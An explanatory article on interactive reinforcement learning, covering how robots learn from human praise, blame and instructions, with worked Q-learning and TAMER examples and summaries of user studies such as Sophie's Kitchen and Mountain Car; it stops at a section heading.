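# Teaching robots with praise, blame and instructions together

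## What does praise tell a learning robot, and what does an instruction tell it?

Interactive reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a person, the teacher, helps a real or simulated robot while it learns a task by trial and error. The teacher can judge what the robot has just done by saying "good" or "wrong" or by pressing a button. The teacher can also tell the robot what to do, with instructions such as "go left", "use the bowl" or "a bit further to the right". Judging takes little effort but gives the robot little information. Instructions give it more, but their usefulness depends on how well the teacher knows the task. Much of the research is on how one robot can learn from both.

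### How a robot learns without a teacher

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Suppose a delivery robot that has to find its charging dock is at a junction with three exits. The left exit leads to a corridor with the dock at its far end, the right exit leads to a storeroom, and straight ahead is a locked door.

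A state is the information the agent has about its situation, such as "at the junction" or "in the left corridor". Turning left, turning right and driving straight on are actions. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, often a set of probabilities. Before learning, the robot's policy at the junction might be to take each exit with probability one third.

The task's designer sets an environment reward, say 10 points for reaching the dock and 0 for everything else. The agent has to maximise its total reward over the long run, and the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, ten points that arrive one step later are worth nine now. The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total discounted future reward from taking action a in state s.

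With accurate Q-values the choice is easy, since the agent only has to take the action with the highest one. The work lies in learning them. Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, corrects one Q-value after every step. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey of the field, give the rule in this form:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

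Here s is the state the robot was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received and s′ is the state it ended up in. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available in s′. The expression in brackets is the error, which is what the step turned out to be worth minus the robot's earlier estimate. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error added to that estimate.

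Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and every Q-value starts at 0. On its first trip, the robot happens to turn left. It receives no reward, and the Q-values in the corridor are all still 0, so Q(junction, left) stays at 0. The robot then drives down the corridor to the dock, and Q(corridor, forward) rises from 0 to 5. The value of turning left first changes on the second trip, to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. It reaches 4.5 on the third trip and settles near 9 after many more.

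The value of a distant reward therefore spreads back one step per trip. If the route takes ten steps, the robot has to complete it nine times and start a tenth trip before the first step gains any value. The robot also has to keep trying exits that look poor, because the Q-value of an exit it has never taken is only the number it started with. Designers commonly have the robot take the best-looking action most of the time and a random action with some small probability. A teacher at the junction could spare the robot much of this trial and error.

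### Judging an action and naming one

Evaluative feedback indicates how good or bad a past action was, but not what would have been better. Najar and Chetouani list several forms: a number between −1 and 1, a plain plus or minus, the labels "correct" and "wrong", or praise alone ("Good!", "Bravo!"). Teachers have delivered it through buttons, speech, gestures and recordings of brain activity. When software converts this feedback into a number that the agent learns from, that number is called a human reward. The environment reward also evaluates actions, but the designer sets it in advance, whereas a human reward comes from somebody watching.

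Directive feedback is any signal that indicates what to do or which way to change, such as "go left" or "you should have gone left".

Textbooks use much the same contrast to separate reinforcement learning from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the correct answers. Purely evaluative feedback depends entirely on the action the agent took, whereas purely instructive feedback is independent of it. At the junction, "left" is the correct answer whichever way the robot was about to turn. An agent that learns from evaluation alone therefore has to explore. If turning right gets a mark of 0.6, the agent can find out whether another exit would get 0.9 only by trying the others.

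Directive feedback can be divided further by whether the signal comes before or after the action and by whether it names one action or several.

| Signal | Timing | Actions it names | At the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | After the action | None | "Good"; "wrong" |
| Guidance | Before the action | Several | "Left or right, not straight on" |
| Instruction | Before the action | One | "Go left" |
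| Correction | After the action | One, or all those in some direction | "You should have gone left"; "further left" |

An instruction applies to the robot's current state, but a correction applies to a state the robot has already left, so the agent has to link the correction to that earlier state. If the robot has passed through several states since then, the agent also has to work out which one the teacher meant. Praise and blame raise the same problem, known as credit assignment.

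The division follows Najar and Chetouani's taxonomy closely, though their labels differ in places. Their broadest term is "advice", which covers everything a teacher can communicate without demonstrating the task. They split it into general advice, which a person can write down before learning starts ("if a corridor is blocked, turn back"), and contextual advice, which depends on the state in which the teacher gives it. Contextual advice includes guidance, which concerns future actions, and feedback, which concerns past ones. An instruction is guidance that suggests a single action. It can be low-level, such as "go left", or high-level, such as "go to the dock", where the robot has to work out the steps itself. The term "directive feedback" uses "feedback" more broadly than they do, because it includes signals that come before an action.

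Other authors use the same words differently. Najar and Chetouani found "advice" applied to if-then rules, preferences between states, explanations, instructions, evaluative feedback and sometimes demonstrations. "Guidance" can mean any help, a nudge to the agent's exploration, or a short list of permitted actions. "Feedback" means evaluation in many papers and correction in some. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) separates "evaluative" from "informative" advice, and includes facts about the environment and suggestions about how to explore under "informative". Two papers that report success with "human feedback" may have tested different signals, so it helps to check what the teachers could do before comparing results.

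People do not always keep praise and instruction separate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) found that people used a reward button to steer a robot's next action as well as to judge its last one.

### How far each signal narrows the choice

Suppose the robot comes to a larger junction with eight exits, only one of which is right, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Information is usually measured in bits, and one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Narrowing eight exits to one takes three halvings, from eight to four to two to one, so the robot needs three bits to identify the right exit.

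The robot tries one of the eight exits. If the teacher says "wrong", seven possibilities remain, and the robot has gained log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. If the teacher says "right", the robot gains all three bits, but that happens on the first attempt only one time in eight. On average, the first verdict gives about 0.54 bits. If the robot tries the exits in random order without repeating any, the right one is equally likely to come at any position, so the robot needs (1 + 2 + … + 8)/8 = 4.5 attempts on average. A correct instruction gives all three bits before the robot moves. Guidance such as "one of these two" gives two bits and leaves 1.5 attempts on average.

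Bignold and colleagues state that recommending one of n actions conveys log₂ n bits, while a yes-or-no verdict conveys one. A verdict can convey at most one bit on average, and only when "right" and "wrong" are equally likely beforehand. With eight exits, that happens only once the robot has eliminated six. Blame is therefore least informative at the start of learning, and the gap between blame and instruction widens with the number of actions. Among 64 exits, "wrong" conveys about 0.02 bits and a correct instruction conveys six.

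The robot needs 45 attempts on average to learn the way through ten such junctions in a row if the teacher judges every turn, and ten instructions if the teacher names every turn. It needs far more attempts if the teacher judges only whole routes, since ten junctions with eight exits each make more than a billion routes.

These figures overstate how much both signals convey. They assume that the teacher never errs and that "right" means the best exit, though a teacher may say "good" to any acceptable one. Errors reduce the information in both signals, but an instruction still conveys more than a first verdict. If the teacher names the right exit 80% of the time and otherwise names one of the other seven at random, the instruction conveys about 1.7 bits instead of 3. If the teacher's verdicts are correct 80% of the time, the first verdict conveys about 0.13 bits instead of 0.54. Even an instruction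 from a teacher who names the right exit slightly less than half the time conveys as much as the first verdict from a teacher who never errs.

That last comparison holds only if the agent treats the instruction as evidence and weighs it correctly. An agent that simply obeys will take the wrong exit every time the teacher names it. Bignold and colleagues warn that if poor advice steers an agent away from certain actions before it has tried them, the agent may never find the best policy. Blame does less damage in this respect because the agent has already tried the action and seen what followed.

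### What the teacher has to know

The calculation measures the information that reaches the robot, but not what the teacher needs to know to send it. A person can often see that something went badly, such as a robot dropping a cup, without knowing what would have been better. It is harder to say whether the robot should have gripped more tightly, approached from the side or used the other hand, and harder still to express the answer in terms of the joints and motors it controls.

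Bignold and colleagues' main argument for evaluation is that it requires less knowledge from the teacher. A person who evaluates need not know the solution and only has to assess a result, which is easier because they can already see it. A person who recommends actions usually has to know the correct one in advance, which takes a better understanding of the environment and of the robot's position in it. Recommending also takes more time and effort as the environment grows and more actions become available. At the eight-exit junction, then, the number of exits makes a correct instruction more valuable but also makes the teacher less likely to be able to give one.

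Praise or blame is also easier for a robot to process than an instruction. It is one of two values or a single number, and the program only has to raise or lower a reward. An instruction in speech or gesture has to be translated into one of the robot's own actions, so somebody has to link the word "left" to the motor command, or the robot has to learn the link. Bignold and colleagues list this as the second difficulty with informative advice and say it helps explain why earlier research used evaluation more widely. TAMER, a 2009 method in which the agent learns to predict a person's approval, needs no vocabulary.

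Which signal works better depends on what the teacher knows. A teacher who knows a building well should just say "left" at a junction. A teacher watching a six-legged robot with an odd gait may only be able to say reliably that the last attempt was worse than the one before. Most tasks include both kinds of situation. The teacher may know the way to the kitchen but not how the gripper should close, so it is practical for a robot to accept both signals.

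### The idea before 2000

Najar and Chetouani trace the idea of teaching machines by telling them things to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that one might teach a machine as one teaches a child, by pointing things out and naming them. McCarthy (1958) made a more definite proposal in *Programs with Common Sense*. He described an "advice taker", a program whose behaviour a person could improve "merely by making statements to it", while knowing little or nothing about how it worked inside. He argued that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it.

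McCarthy also distinguished between imperatives and declarative sentences. Programmers instruct machines mostly in imperatives, while people instruct each other mostly in declaratives that describe the situation, with a few imperatives to say what they want. Imperatives are quicker to carry out and assume no previous knowledge. Declaratives let the learner use its previous knowledge, and the teacher needs to know less about the learner's current state. For example, "The dock is at the end of the north corridor" would help a robot anywhere in the building if it could work out from the sentence which way to turn, whereas "Go left" helps it at only one junction. The contextual instructions in Najar and Chetouani's survey are imperatives, so they require less reasoning from the machine, but the teacher has to repeat them in every new state.

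The advice taker was a proposal. According to Najar and Chetouani, Hayes-Roth and colleagues implemented the first advice-taking system in 1981, giving a card-playing program its rules and rules of thumb as LISP expressions. Their framework for learning from advice had five steps: receive the advice, convert it into an internal representation, make that usable, integrate it with existing knowledge, and judge its value. The last step is the easiest to neglect, and an agent that also receives rewards can do it by comparing the advice with what happened next.

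Utgoff and Clouse (1991), in *Two Kinds of Training Information for Evaluation Function Learning*, tested a program that combined learning from an expert's choices with learning from consequences. The program scored positions in a search problem with an evaluation function, a weighted sum of features of each position. It learned from future payoff by correcting its score for a position towards the score of the best position reachable from it, much as Q-learning does. It also learned from the expert's choices. If the expert prefers position C to positions B and D, the weights have to make C score better than each of them. This constrains only the order of the scores, so it is easier to satisfy than a requirement on their exact values.

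They tested three programs on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. One program learned from payoff alone and one from the expert alone. The third learned from payoff throughout and consulted the expert only when its last prediction was off by more than 0.9 moves, so it asked often at first and less as its predictions improved. Each training run through the puzzle counted as one trial.

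| Disks | Payoff alone | Expert alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 107 trials, no questions | 1 trial, 7 questions | 1 trial, 6 questions |
| 4 | 496 trials, no questions | 2 trials, 30 questions | 1 trial, 14 questions |
| 5 | Never learned the best solution | 1 trial, 31 questions | 1 trial, 24 questions |

With four disks, 14 questions to the expert replaced 495 trials. The combined program also needed fewer than half as many questions as the program that relied entirely on the expert, but it adjusted its weights more often (131 times against 9). Utgoff and Clouse concluded that there is no point in ignoring either source, and that a learner can apply both corrections to the same function.

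The experiment used only a tiny puzzle. Its "expert" was an exhaustive search that always found the best move, so the results do not show how the method copes with a person's mistakes. Utgoff and Clouse expected the payoff signal to repair any flaws that came from trusting a fallible expert, but they did not test this. The payoff also came from the puzzle itself, not from a person. Like praise, it evaluates actions, but it is consistent and tied to the goal, which a person's praise may not be.

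A year later, the same two researchers applied the idea to reinforcement learning. In *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning*, Clouse and Utgoff (1992) had a teacher propose actions while the agent learned, and the agent treated each proposed action as if it had earned a positive reward. This is a simple way to use an instruction because the rest of the learning algorithm can stay the same, but it loses information. If there are eight exits, "go left" rules out seven of them, yet a bonus for turning left doesn't change the values of those seven.

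Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, kept more of an instruction's content. A person watched a Q-learning agent and occasionally gave it advice, written as instructions in a simple programming language. The system built the advice into the neural network that estimated the agent's action values. Ordinary reinforcement learning then refined it, so experience could correct advice that was vague or partly wrong. Good advice produced statistically significant gains in reward at any stage of training, and later advice could add to those gains. The method also outperformed a naive way of using the same advice. However, the teacher still had to write code, which excluded most people who might want to teach a robot.

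## How do people use reward and instruction when they teach?

Maclin and Shavlik's teachers had to write code, but anyone can give a reward by pressing a button. By the early 2000s, several researchers had let people train robots and game characters with rewards. Most of these researchers treated a person's reward like any other number from the environment, and assumed that people would use it to judge what the agent had just done, as the algorithm required. Thomaz and Breazeal tested that assumption in a simulated kitchen.

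### Sophie's Kitchen

The experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* used a video game in which the player teaches a virtual robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. The objects are flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. To finish, Sophie has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven.

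The bowl can be in five conditions (empty, with flour, with eggs, with both, or mixed) and the tray in three. Combined with the positions of the robot and the objects, these give about 10,000 states, each with two to seven available actions. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, result in an environment reward of −1 and send the robot back to the start. Sophie learns by Q-learning.

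The player teaches with a slider, dragging the mouse up or down to set a reward between −1 and 1 and releasing the button to send it. Sophie keeps working while the player does this. The player can also click on an object to show that the reward is about that object. The learning program did not use these clicks. The researchers recorded them only to find out what people meant by their rewards.

Eighteen people played. The researchers told them they could only send Sophie feedback messages and could not instruct her. They paid each player $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone afterwards. All but one player successfully taught Sophie the task.

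### Praise for the next action

If players had used object rewards purely as feedback, they would have rewarded the object Sophie had just used. For eight players, fewer than half of the object rewards were for that object. Some of the rest might have been late feedback on earlier actions, so the researchers looked for a case with only one plausible reading. They chose positive rewards given to an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it. An empty bowl on the shelf is not progress towards a cake, so the player must be telling Sophie to use it next. Fifteen of the 18 players gave such a reward. In interviews, many said they had used object rewards to show Sophie what to attend to or pick up.

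People who had only a channel for evaluative feedback used it for guidance, but the learning program treated that guidance as feedback on the robot's last action. If Sophie had just put down the spoon when the player praised the bowl, Q-learning raised the value of putting down the spoon. The robot missed the player's suggestion and learned something the player had not meant. Thomaz and Breazeal added a separate mouse button for guidance in the next version of the game. Ho and colleagues later argued more broadly that people use reward to communicate.

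Eighteen people are enough to show that this habit is common, but too few to measure precisely how common. If they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 59% to 96% for 15 out of 18, and from about 22% to 69% for eight out of 18. The interface also matters, because players could point to objects by clicking on them, which a plain slider would not have allowed. People with a plain slider may want to guide the robot just as much, but their guidance would look like ordinary praise in the records.

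### More praise than blame

On average, 69.8% of the players' rewards were positive. Most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so the robot's improvement does not explain the figure. Bignold and colleagues found a similar bias in ten students who judged the actions of a simulated car. On average, 66% of their judgements were positive, and the share was at least 57% for every student.

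Thomaz and Breazeal suggested two explanations. Players may have felt that Sophie needed encouragement, and several said in interviews that they expected the robot to learn better from praise. Or they may have stopped using blame because it seemed to have no effect. When a Q-learning agent receives a negative reward, it only lowers one of its action values, so the player sees no reaction until the robot returns to the same state and chooses a different action.

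A third possibility is that some of the praise was guidance. A player who wants Sophie to pick up the bowl will naturally mark the bowl green. Guidance cannot explain all of the extra praise, since the students with the car had no objects to point at and still praised more than they blamed. Neither experiment distinguishes between these explanations, though the remedy depends on which is right. Players who stopped blaming the robot because nothing happened might blame it more if it visibly reacted, but players who were trying to be kind probably would not.

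### Teachers respond to the learner they think they have

Players sent 0.77 rewards per action on average. The rate rose over the first three quarters of training, until many were rewarding nearly every action, although the researchers had expected it to fall as players got used to the game. In interviews, players said they had realised at some point that their feedback was helping, even though Sophie did not respond at once. Many described Sophie as improving in sudden stages, which is a fair description of how Q-learning looks from outside. The timing of the rewards suited the algorithm badly, because early rewards help it more than late ones.

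Many players tried object rewards at the start but later stopped, saying that these "did not seem to be working". The program was in fact ignoring those clicks. A designer who saw only the last quarter of these sessions might conclude that people have little interest in pointing at objects.

Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, studied how people understand a learning robot. They showed 34 people clips of two simulated robots early, midway and late in training. One was a cleaning robot that learned by Q-learning to cross a room, pick up dirt and avoid vases. The other was an arm that learned to push a box of medicine across a table. The observers could not intervene, but they rated how much each robot had learned and described what they thought was happening.

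Observers' ratings of progress closely matched the robots' real progress, but their accounts of how the robots worked were much less accurate. The researchers counted 90 statements that the robot chose its actions for their expected results, often by planning or exploring systematically, and 49 that described its choices as random or as trial and error. One observer thought a robot had divided the room into four quadrants. In an earlier round of interviews, some people supposed that the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward had nothing to do with safety. A Q-learning agent does compare expected rewards, but it has no map and makes no plan. The questionnaire partly encouraged such answers by asking what goals and knowledge the robot had.

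Teachers will also adapt to a robot that is not learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, the teaching had no effect on what the robot knew, but scripted movements and gaze made it look responsive. The teachers still changed their demonstrations, exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing. Teachers may therefore change their approach because of what a robot appears to do, rather than what it has learned.

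### Judging compared with advising

The Sophie players had to give guidance through a channel meant for judging the agent's actions. Bignold and colleagues instead gave each teacher one type of signal and compared the groups. Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning each helped an agent through one episode of Mountain Car, a standard test problem. A car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed.

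Ten students evaluated the car's actions. At each step they could approve of its last action, which added 1 to its reward, or disapprove, which subtracted 1. The other ten could instruct the car to go left or right at the next step, and the car went that way. Everyone had half a second per step to respond, but they could adjust that time or do nothing. They continued until they thought the car had learned or they grew tired.

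The students who gave instructions did better on almost every measure:

- **Accuracy.** Their advice matched the best action about twice as often as the other group's verdicts did, and it varied less from person to person.
- **Amount.** They gave advice in more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037). As a share of the steps in which they could have advised, the rate was almost double (p = 0.11).
- **Duration.** Bignold and colleagues concluded that they were willing to help for longer. Most students in both groups were content with the time they had spent.
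- **Confidence.** They rated their own accuracy higher and felt that the car followed their advice better (p = 0.11).

The gap in accuracy is surprising because evaluating an action is supposed to be easier than giving an instruction. Bignold and colleagues attribute much of it to timing. When the car is rolling to the right, the best action is to accelerate right for several steps in a row, so an instruction to go right is still correct if it arrives one step late. But if the car accelerates left and the student presses "wrong" one step late, the car may already have switched to accelerating right, and the correct action gets marked as wrong. This happens often because an untrained car switches actions almost at random. The errors fit this explanation, since the instructions were wrong mostly in the states where the best action changes.

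The advantage therefore depends partly on the task. In a building where the correct exit differed at every junction, a late "left" would do as much harm as a late "wrong". The main difficulty of giving instructions is having to know the answer, and the researchers removed it by explaining the best strategy to every student beforehand and offering only two directions. The study therefore didn't test Bignold and colleagues' own argument that evaluation requires less knowledge from the teacher.

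The statistical evidence is also weak. The students advised in 9.15 steps each on average, so the experiment yielded only 183 pieces of advice. Bignold and colleagues counted results as significant up to p = 0.1146, which is the p-value of one of their comparisons. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference in the number of steps is significant, but the differences in the rate of advice and in how well the car seemed to follow it are not. The difference in accuracy is the strongest result.

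### What teachers choose when they have a choice

Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, let people choose between evaluating a robot and instructing it, as someone teaching a robot at home normally could. They filmed a real robot arm preparing a salad and showed online participants six clips of about 20 seconds each. In two clips the arm added the right ingredient. In the others it added dishwasher pods, poured from an empty cup, failed to grasp the tomatoes or spilled onion beside the bowl. After each clip, one group could rate the behaviour as good or bad, or name an action such as "move to left" or "close gripper". They also marked the part of the clip their feedback referred to. A second group typed whatever they liked.

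When people could choose between evaluating the robot and naming an action, they evaluated significantly more often when it succeeded and named an action significantly more often when it failed. These named actions were corrections in the sense used here, because they came after the event. Errors also led people to spend longer on their teaching and to refer to shorter stretches of the clip. This makes sense because a robot told only "bad" has to guess what was wrong, while there is little to add to "good" after a success.

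The result may also help explain the bias towards praise. If people prefer to correct a failure but the interface offers only a reward button, some may send nothing when the robot fails. Praise would then outnumber blame even if the teacher noticed every mistake. Huang and colleagues did not test this. Their participants also responded to recordings, so they never saw whether the robot took their advice.

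Findings differ on when teachers use each signal in longer lessons. In *Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student* (Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues, 2011), 12 people taught the control system of a simulated drone to find cargo boats and measure their radiation. A hidden person played the system, because teachers in earlier work had switched to something close to programming once they noticed a real program's limits. The teachers could demonstrate a procedure by grouping commands, label objects as examples, or send up to three happy or frowning faces.

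Teachers used the faces least of the three, and mostly late in the lesson. Only 7.5% of the faces came in the first phase, 30% in the second and 62.5% in the last, while the use of demonstrations hardly changed. Kaochar and colleagues took this to mean that people use reward to fine-tune behaviour they have already taught in other ways. In two pilot studies where teachers could type freely, they mixed the signals, giving a step, defining a word and saying "that was good" within the same stretch of teaching. They gave a small physical robot more complex instructions when it was doing well and simpler ones when it made mistakes.

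Christofi and Baraka found the opposite order in *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback* (2024). Their 58 participants taught a simulated arm three reaching tasks with a limited budget of demonstrations and evaluative feedback, and tended to use the feedback first. *Human Teaching Patterns in Interactive Robot Learning from Multiple Teaching Modalities* (Christofi, Tichelaar and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency, according to Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens in *Teaching is a Process* (2026).

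The tasks probably account for the difference. In the drone task, the pupil could do nothing useful until somebody explained what a cargo boat was, so at first there was nothing to praise. A reaching arm moves from the start, and anyone can see whether it is getting closer. A budget may also lead people to save their demonstrations until they know where the arm needs them. An algorithm that assumes instructions come first and praise later would suit the people teaching the drone task but be wrong for those teaching the arm.

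### What teachers would do without an interface

In most of these studies, the researchers decided in advance which signals a teacher could send. Hilpert and colleagues argue that this hides what people would naturally do, because teachers adapt their methods to the interface and the robot's flaws. The Sophie players did this when they gave up clicking on objects. To avoid this problem, Hilpert's team also asked the 34 observers of the cleaning robot and the arm, after each of the six clips, how they would help the robot learn better. The 204 answers contained five kinds of signal.

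| Signal | An answer of this kind |
|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | Reward the robot for turning towards the dirt |
| Corrective advice | Slow the arm down and stop its sideways movements |
| Demonstration | Get behind the medicine and push it across the table |
| Information sharing | Give the robot a map of the dirt and the furniture |
| Withholding | Change nothing once the robot has begun to learn the best path |

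Existing algorithms accept evaluation, correction and demonstration as signals, but shared information, such as a map of the furniture, helps only a robot that can work out what to do with it. Such a map is a declarative statement of the kind McCarthy wanted his advice taker to use. Neither of the robots in the clips could have worked out how to use one. Many of these observers credited the robot with a mental map, though, and people who believe that have good reason to offer it facts.

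Many answers were not messages to the robot. Hilpert and colleagues describe people who acted as coaches, giving feedback and advice while the robot worked. Others thought like engineers and wanted to add a sensor for large objects or a better gripper. Still others, whom the researchers call designers, wanted to change the task, for instance by removing some of the vases. The same person could move between these roles. A teacher who thinks the robot needs a better gripper can express very little of that with a reward slider, and may blame the robot for something it cannot fix by changing its behaviour.

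The answers also show that "good" can have two meanings. Some people judged the robot against the task and noted that it failed even to touch the box, while others compared it with its own earlier attempts and praised its aim because it had improved. If the arm missed by less than before, the first group would blame it and the second would praise it for the same movement.

Hilpert and colleagues combine triggers (what prompts the teacher to step in), objectives, signals and strategies in a framework they call TOSS. It is a useful list of things a teacher may want to do, but it comes from a questionnaire in which people described help they never had to give, such as adding a new sensor. One researcher sorted most of the answers, although senior colleagues reviewed the sorting and a workshop of 26 people checked the finished framework. The same 34 participants also supplied the accounts of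 how robots learn, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

### Small samples and simulated kitchens

In a small study in a simulated kitchen, 15 players praised an empty bowl or tray, which is enough to show that designers cannot safely assume, as they had, that people use reward only to judge the past. The simulation recorded every click alongside the exact state of the world, so the test with the empty bowl was much easier to carry out than it would be on video of a real kitchen.

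The same study is a poor guide to how much guidance or praise a household robot would receive. Sophie's players could see the whole kitchen at once and click on any object. If the eggs went into the oven, the game restarted, but a physical robot's mistake would have to be cleaned up, so a teacher might well blame sooner or try to step in before the mistake. The players also had more experience of machine learning than most people (3.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7), and they taught in a single session.

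Averages from small groups also hide differences between teachers. With ten teachers per group, researchers can hardly tell whether a difference in results comes from the signals or from the people who used them. In the drone study, most people mixed their methods, but some tried to teach entirely by labelling examples and two used only procedures. Christofi and Baraka saw signs that gender may influence teaching strategy. In *Towards Engaging Teaching Interfaces for Mobile Robots* (2025), people with more experience of technology gave more accurate demonstrations. Fang, Yu and colleagues' *CHARM* (2025) uses teachers' personal characteristics to help predict the signals they will send. According to Hilpert and colleagues, many algorithms treat variation between teachers as noise, but Huang's *Leveraging Variation in Human Feedback Expression to Enable Natural Human Teaching for Robots* (2025)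 treats it as information about how the teacher sees the robot.

Online studies can have larger samples. For *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025), Richter, Wersing and Vollmer assigned 50 people to each of three groups, but participants again taught a virtual robot, this time a number puzzle. Studies with a physical robot over many lessons take far more work. One of the few is *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot* (2023), in which 40 people taught a robot in person across 200 sessions.

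## How does a robot learn from praise and blame alone?

A robot that receives only "good" and "wrong" needs a rule for changing its behaviour in response, and the right rule depends on what the teacher means by those words. If "good" is a grade for the last action, the robot can learn to predict the teacher's grades and choose the action it expects to score highest, as in TAMER. If "good" is fallible evidence that the action was right, the robot can count the verdicts and calculate the probability that it was, as in a method called Advise. If "good" means "better than what you usually do", the robot should make that action more likely, as in Convergent COACH. The same feedback changes the robot's behaviour differently under each rule, and occasionally in opposite directions.

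### TAMER: predicting the teacher's verdict

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, introduced the method for the computer game Tetris, and Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, extended it to tasks in which the agent acts too fast for a person to judge each action. The name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A TAMER agent ignores the environment reward and learns a function, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the human reward for action a in state s. At every time step it goes through the same loop:

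1. Check whether the teacher has sent any feedback since the previous step.
2. If so, compare it with the prediction for the last action and move the prediction part of the way towards it. If not, change nothing.
3. Observe the current state and predict the human reward for each available action.
4. Take the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose the delivery robot is back at its junction with three exits. All its predictions start at 0, and each time the teacher responds, the prediction for the chosen exit moves halfway towards the teacher's signal. The robot happens to turn right, the teacher presses "wrong" (−1), and the prediction for turning right falls to −0.5. On its next visit it drives at the locked door and gets another −1. On the third visit only the left exit still has a prediction of 0, so the robot turns left, the teacher presses "good" (+1), and the prediction rises to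 0.5. The robot now turns left every time, whereas a Q-learning robot would have to wait for the dock's value to spread back along the route.

The robot learns nothing from the teacher's silence, since the teacher may have looked away, left the room or stopped because the robot is doing well. If the teacher leaves, the robot therefore keeps its current behaviour.

A TAMER agent considers only the next human reward, which amounts to Q-learning with a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone reason that a teacher who praises the left turn already knows that the corridor leads to the dock, so the praise accounts for later consequences. The agent then has to link feedback only to the last few seconds rather than to everything it has done since the start. The drawback is that the teacher has to show the robot what is correct in every kind of situation, because praise on arrival at the dock would teach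 it only about the last step.

The robot also doesn't need to explore at random if the teacher blames every poor action, because blame eventually lowers the prediction for that action below the prediction for another. This doesn't work when the teacher is unaware of a better action. For example, if the teacher praises the first acceptable exit, the robot never tries the others.

### Which action did the teacher mean?

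In Tetris the agent acted less than once per second, so a teacher could respond to each move. In Mountain Car, the task with the underpowered car, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and by the time a person pressed a key it had already taken another action. Knox and Stone therefore divided each signal among recent steps. A step's share, or credit, is the probability that the teacher was responding to it.

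For Mountain Car, they assumed that a teacher's delay was equally likely to be any length from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If the steps line up with the moment of the signal, the shares are as follows.

| When the step took place | Overlap with the 0.2–0.6 second window | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s before the signal | None | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s before | 0.10 s | 0.10 / 0.4 = 0.25 |
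| 0.30 to 0.45 s before | 0.15 s | 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s before | 0.15 s | 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375 |

The agent multiplies its prediction for each of these steps by the step's share, adds up the results, and compares the total with the signal. It then corrects each prediction in proportion to the step's share. If all the predictions are 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the teacher sends +1, the predictions rise by 0, 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.1875.

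If the teacher had only one step in mind, at least 62.5% of the credit goes to other steps. Over many signals these errors partly cancel out, because different actions surround the right one each time. The errors also matter less in Mountain Car because neighbouring steps often deserve the same feedback. That helps less when the car is untrained and switches actions erratically, which caused problems for Bignold and colleagues' students.

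### What teachers achieved with TAMER

In Tetris, the player stacks falling pieces to fill complete lines, which then disappear. Nine people each practised on two agents and then trained a third, using one key for praise and one for blame. Knox and Stone compared the results with published figures for methods that learned without a teacher.

| Method | Lines per game at the third game | Best average | Games needed to reach it |
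|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Cross-entropy search | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER was far ahead after three games, but the best automatic method eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines. Most teachers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent play any better. The agent had no other source of information, so it stopped improving when the feedback stopped.

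Nineteen people taught agents to solve Mountain Car. Each person did one practice run and two that counted, with 20 attempts at the hill per run. Knox and Stone compared the taught agents with two versions of Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, one tuned to do well over three attempts and the other over 20. On average, the taught agents did better than the version tuned for three attempts throughout. They beat the version tuned for 20 for about the first five attempts and were comparable after that. Agents with the five best teachers consistently beat both versions, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20. The four teachers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other 15, but four people are too few to show that expertise makes no difference.

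Both results suggest that praise and blame are most useful early in learning. Knox and Stone proposed combining them with environment reward, which could then refine the behaviour.

### A physical robot and what its teacher could not see

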